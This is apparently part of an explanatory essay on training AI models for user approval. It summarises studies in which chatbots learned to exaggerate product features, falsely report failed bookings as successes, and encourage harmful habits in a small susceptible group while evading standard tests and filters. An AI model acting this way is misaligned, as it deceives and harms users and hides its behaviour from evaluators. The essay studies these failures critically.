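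Rewarding accuracy also requires a way to identify the right answer. Tests can check code, and answers to reading questions can be compared with known answers, but neither approach works for advice about a quarrel. Automatic detection of misleading answers may not solve this problem. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly detected flaws that researchers had planted, but it did little better than chance on the errors that arose from ordinary RLHF.

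### Asking users after they know the outcome

Users eventually find out whether some kinds of advice were good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, and only the chatbot can see which of three models has it. A customer who rates the conversation immediately is rating how well they expect the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating.

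The researchers used a larger language model to play the customers and compare pairs of conversations. In one version, it judged each conversation before seeing the outcome. In the other, called hindsight feedback, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as the customer finding out that the television wasn't 8K. With hindsight feedback, the chatbot can't gain by exaggerating, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what it told the customer.

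Training on immediate ratings made the simulated customers steadily more satisfied while their purchases got worse. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, each of whom used one of them. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 right after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their needs:

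| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for a product that fails to meet the customer's need and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option. The researchers measured regret by whether buyers returned the product.

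The first row shows why immediate approval is a poor guide here. The two chatbots looked equally good until people learned what they had bought, so a side-by-side test before then would probably have missed the difference.

The study favoured hindsight in some ways. It used only ten shopping scenarios, each with a clear requirement, and the participants weren't buying anything for themselves. The simulated outcomes were also simple. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences can unfold in several stages, which a single follow-up question may not capture.

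Online shops could use real product returns in a similar way. But feedback collected after the outcome can't correct a mistaken preference that the user still holds. A user who enjoyed flattery about a business plan may still be pleased with the answer months later if they never learn why the business failed.

### Harm to a small group of users

Training for approval can also change how a chatbot treats a few users without affecting most others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models that played the users. These simulated users gave positive or negative feedback on single conversations, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on this feedback.

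The experiments covered four settings: talking about personal problems, booking travel, deciding whether to do something risky, and discussing politics. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of them. When the simulated users rewarded bad answers, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds, such as encouraging users' harmful habits and claiming that failed bookings had succeeded.

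That result is partly built into the design, because the researchers told the simulated users what to reward. They also tested conversations about personal problems in which only 2% of the users were susceptible. More surprisingly, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged their harmful habits, but gave everyone else sound advice. It could do this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

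Training can teach a chatbot to treat a group differently even if it makes up only 2% of users. Suppose 98% of users approve only of sound advice and 2% only of encouragement. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that gives each group what it likes gets 100%. That 2-point gain might look like a minor improvement in an A/B test like those OpenAI ran on GPT-4o. But in conversations with the smaller group, encouragement raises approval from 0% to 100%, so training can strongly reinforce it there.

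Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. With 2% of users susceptible, the chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were about the same as before training, probably because the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the bad behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples improved the chatbot's test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

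The experiment involved no real users, so it shows what a model can learn from such feedback but not how many people give it. Meta's live test with hearts involved real users and found milder changes, but its results were averages, which could hide serious harm to a small group. A chatbot that remembers past conversations would also have more information to tell users apart.

### Meta's Arena entry

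In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta hadn't released that version to the public. LMArena later tested the public version, which came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies.

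Meta described its Arena entry as a chat-tuned model, one of several versions it was testing. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name.

The 30-place difference shows how much tuning for votes can change a model's ranking, although a small difference in score can move a model many places. It doesn't show that the experimental version was worse at other tasks, and LMArena didn't say in its statement whose preferences Meta used. But the experimental version fell when LMArena corrected for emoji and tone, which suggests that some voters chose it for its style.

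### Krea and the "AI look"

Krea, which makes image-generation tools, blames general preference data for part of the artificial style called the "AI look". According to Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea*, the company found that public preference datasets often led to excessive symmetry, soft textures and bland compositions. It got better results with smaller, carefully selected datasets of under a million images and with preference data it collected itself.

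In *the rise of opinionated models*, Breunig (2025) quotes a passage, apparently from Krea, that attributes the problem to mixing different people's tastes. If one person loves fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, a model trained on both people's choices may satisfy neither.

Training for quick approval can make a model worse even if everybody chooses carefully. Suppose half of the users like fashion photographs and half like minimalist drawings. Each group picks its favourite style over a bland picture 80% of the time, but picks the bland picture over the other group's style 95% of the time. Overall, users then pick the bland picture over either style 57.5% of the time, which gives it a score about 0.3 points higher. If the generator starts by producing all three kinds of picture equally often, RLHF with β = 0.1 makes it produce the bland picture 91% of the time, although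 it is neither group's favourite.

This is a developer's view of its own product, and Krea had a commercial reason to present its model as different. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, from the company that released the model with Krea, also describes oversaturated textures as a known problem in image generators. It reports that the new model did about as well in human preference tests as one of Black Forest Labs' closed models. That suggests a model can have a distinctive style without losing votes, but the models may have differed in more than their preference data. A clearer test would train one copy of a generator on the public choices and another on Krea's, then ask people with different tastes to use each copy for their own work.
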